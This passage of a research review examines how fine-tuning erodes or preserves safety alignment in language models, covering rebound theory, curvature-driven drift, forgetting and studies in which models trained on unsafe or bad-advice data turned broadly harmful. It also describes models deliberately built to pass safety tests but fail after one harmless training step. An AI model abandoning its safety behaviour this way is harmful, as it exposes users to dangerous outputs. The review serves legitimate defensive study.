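$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right).$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised compression rates, $l$ is the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes roughly 1,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiffer spring less.

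The proof assumes that sequence probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this the theory's main limitation. The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent, which is hard to believe when both are ordinary English. Independence would mean that a sequence's frequency in the alignment data would not help predict its frequency in the pretraining data.

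I'd put more weight on a different problem, which is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together.

Later fine-tuning usually includes neither the pretraining text nor the alignment data. Even in joint training, adding the later fine-tuning data $D_3$ shrinks the other two datasets' shares in the same proportion, so a 1,000-to-1 ratio between them would not change. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because Ji and colleagues interpret a rise in the normalised rate as worse compression, but their formula subtracts the compression rate from a constant, which would make a rise an improvement. The case for elasticity therefore depends mostly on their experiments.

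### Resistance and rebound in experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' responses, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' responses gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. This is consistent with resistance, but the loss also depends on how varied the target responses are, and earlier checkpoints may write more predictable text.

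In the rebound experiments, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models given more examples in the first stage started with better scores, but in the second stage their scores fell faster, then more slowly, and ended up worse.

Rebound also increased with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same trend as pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

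Any theory of learning predicts some decline, because the later examples favour the opposite behaviour. The change in ranking is harder to explain, because evidence adds up under Bayes' rule, so a model that has seen 10,000 safe answers should remain safer than one that has seen 1,000 after both see the same unsafe ones. The effect of scale is more ambiguous, since larger and better-trained models may learn faster from any examples. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order of the film reviews, larger models again changed faster, which fits either explanation.

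### Rebound force and driving force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes $S$, the probability of an aligned response. In the simplest case, with one-token responses and no influence between different tokens' scores, the change is proportional to

$$S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\big(\pi_+(y)-\pi_-(y)\big)}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_y \pi_+(y)^2+(1-S)\sum_y \pi_-(y)^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

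Here $p$ is the distribution of the training examples, $\pi_+$ is the model's distribution over its aligned responses alone, and $\pi_-$ is its distribution over the rest. The driving force is positive if the examples look more like the model's aligned responses than its other responses. The rebound force depends only on the model's existing responses and is stronger when they are less varied.

Suppose a model gives aligned responses 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over ten options. The rebound force is −0.89 if the aligned response is always the same, but only −0.08 if the aligned responses are also spread evenly over ten options.

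This formula has no term for the base model. "Rebound" is a slightly misleading name, because the force opposes whatever the model currently favours, whether or not that preference came from the base model. If the training examples come from the model's own distribution, the two forces cancel and $S$ doesn't change on average.

The experiments used base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. Models trained to give safe answers returned quickly to their earlier safety level when they were then trained on unsafe answers, however long the first stage had lasted. Misaligned models reverted just as readily when trained on good advice. The researchers also varied the safety data, from a single fixed refusal to refusals in ten styles. Models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, as the theory predicts.

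This happened even when the later data were Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. However, Huang and colleagues had already used Alpaca to teach the models to follow instructions before the safety training. The later training therefore repeated data that had shaped the models' earlier behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence about unrelated data than it seems.

Models kept some effects of safety training even after opposite training had returned their safety scores to the starting level. In one Gemma run, the average log-probability per token of the safety examples was −1.38 at the start. It was −1.04 after 1,024 steps of safety training and enough opposite training to restore the starting safety score. Models with more safety training in the first stage also relearned safe behaviour faster. Likewise, models with more misalignment training in that stage relearned misaligned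 behaviour faster, so a model that looks repaired may relapse easily.

### Drift from curvature

Training on an unrelated task might seem safe because a model has billions of parameters and its safeguards seem to depend on relatively few directions of change among them. A random update would almost entirely miss those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that real training can miss them at first and then bend towards them. If $\theta^*$ stands for the aligned model's parameters and $g$ for the gradient of the new task's loss, then after a short training time $t$

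$$\theta(t)-\theta^* \approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term is movement in a straight line, and the second comes from the curvature of the loss. If only the second term points in the sensitive directions, movement along them grows as $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so early in training it grows at least as fast as $t^4$, and at that rate doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

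The $t^4$ law requires three conditions: safety has to be concentrated in a few sharply curved directions, the first updates have to be nearly orthogonal to those directions, and the curvature has to bend the path towards them. Springer and colleagues found good evidence for the first condition by measuring curvature on 100 safe responses. They could not measure the third because it required too much computation. The law is therefore a theorem that holds under these conditions, and they have not tested it directly.

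They did test whether movement in the sensitive directions goes with harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned two small instruction-following models, and another language model scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Some runs updated all the weights, while others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights:

| Later training data | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
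| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the harmful datasets moved the models further in the sensitive directions than the harmless ones did, with one exception. The measure didn't work clearly for LoRA. It also uses only the finished update, so it can't show whether curvature turned the update towards those directions during training or the new task pushed the model that way from the start. Because it measures damage as distance from the aligned model, it can't distinguish movement towards the base model from movement elsewhere.

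### What Bayes' rule predicts for harmless data

Suppose an assistant that refuses harmful requests and one that accepts them would give the same answers to a set of mathematics problems. Under Bayes' rule, those answers don't change the odds between the two assistants. If a model fine-tuned on these answers nevertheless starts accepting harmful requests, Bayesian updating can't be the reason. The likelier explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task changes weights that the model used for an earlier one.

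Harmless data aren't always neutral, however. The cautious assistant might add more warnings, which would make the training answers slightly less probable under it. Over enough examples, this small difference can reverse which assistant is more probable. Reversion after harmless training is evidence of forgetting only if the examples don't favour either assistant.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial test. The researchers fine-tuned three families of models on mathematics, sentiment classification and code, using methods designed to prevent forgetting. These methods consistently preserved safety better than ordinary fine-tuning. The best one mixed stored refusals into the new training data, along with the aligned model's original scores for each token. Its success fits both explanations, since the refusals are new evidence for the cautious assistant.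 Other methods added no refusals and instead limited changes to important weights or internal activity. Their success favours the forgetting explanation, although they may also have worked partly by limiting how much the model learned.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, gives clearer evidence that the weights matter. They prove that two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still respond differently to the same update. For instance, two neighbouring layers can be rescaled so that the changes cancel in the output but not in the gradients. They also trained language models that passed ordinary safety tests but became unsafe after one training step on harmless data. The researchers built these models to fail, so the results don't show how common the problem is. But if two models have the same distribution over responses and see the same data, Bayes'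 rule applied to that distribution must give them the same posterior, whereas gradient descent can leave them with different distributions.

Later fine-tuning could also restore an old behaviour by changing the model relatively little, without rebuilding that behaviour from nothing. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can remain compatible with the internal activity of the models they came from. Supplying that earlier activity partway through the network can reverse a trained behaviour, even though the fine-tuned later layers still produce the response. However, this experiment copied the activity in directly instead of training the model further.

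### Aligned behaviour that survives later training

Tice and colleagues tested whether enough harmless training would bring back the base model's behaviour, as it should if there were a general pull in that direction. They took their models with different pretraining data and, after post-training, trained them on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their levels after post-training.

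The model with misaligned documents throughout pretraining is the most informative, because post-training had nearly halved its rate. The rate could therefore have risen back substantially, but it didn't. The other three models had changed little during post-training, so a return to base-model behaviour would have been hard to see. The new data may also have changed the models unusually little, since they had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining and the code came from a collection made for post-training.

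When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on narrow harmful advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture consistently protected better than the others. A pull towards the base model should have protected any model whose base was already well aligned. The harmful examples were evidence for a different kind of assistant, so the result is compatible with both Bayesian updating and forgetting.

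Reinforcement learning may make alignment last longer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model using reinforcement learning, with 5% of the data rewarding traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. The difference was much smaller on medical tests, where the average falls were 0.26 and 0.33 respectively.

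The model with more alignment training lost less, which is the opposite of what you would expect from Ji and colleagues' rebound result. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

The timing of safety training can matter too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested models after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. With ordinary sampling, safety held up best when the safety data was added after roughly the first 20% of pretraining. With a decoding method that searches for safer responses, including the data from the start worked best.

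In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), stopping narrow fine-tuning early often kept the model aligned, though in some cases this lost 13% to 25% of the progress on the new task. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that some examples do much more damage than others, especially those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have written. A developer could therefore leave out the most damaging examples, or stop training once safety starts to fall, without knowing whether the model is returning to its base model's behaviour.
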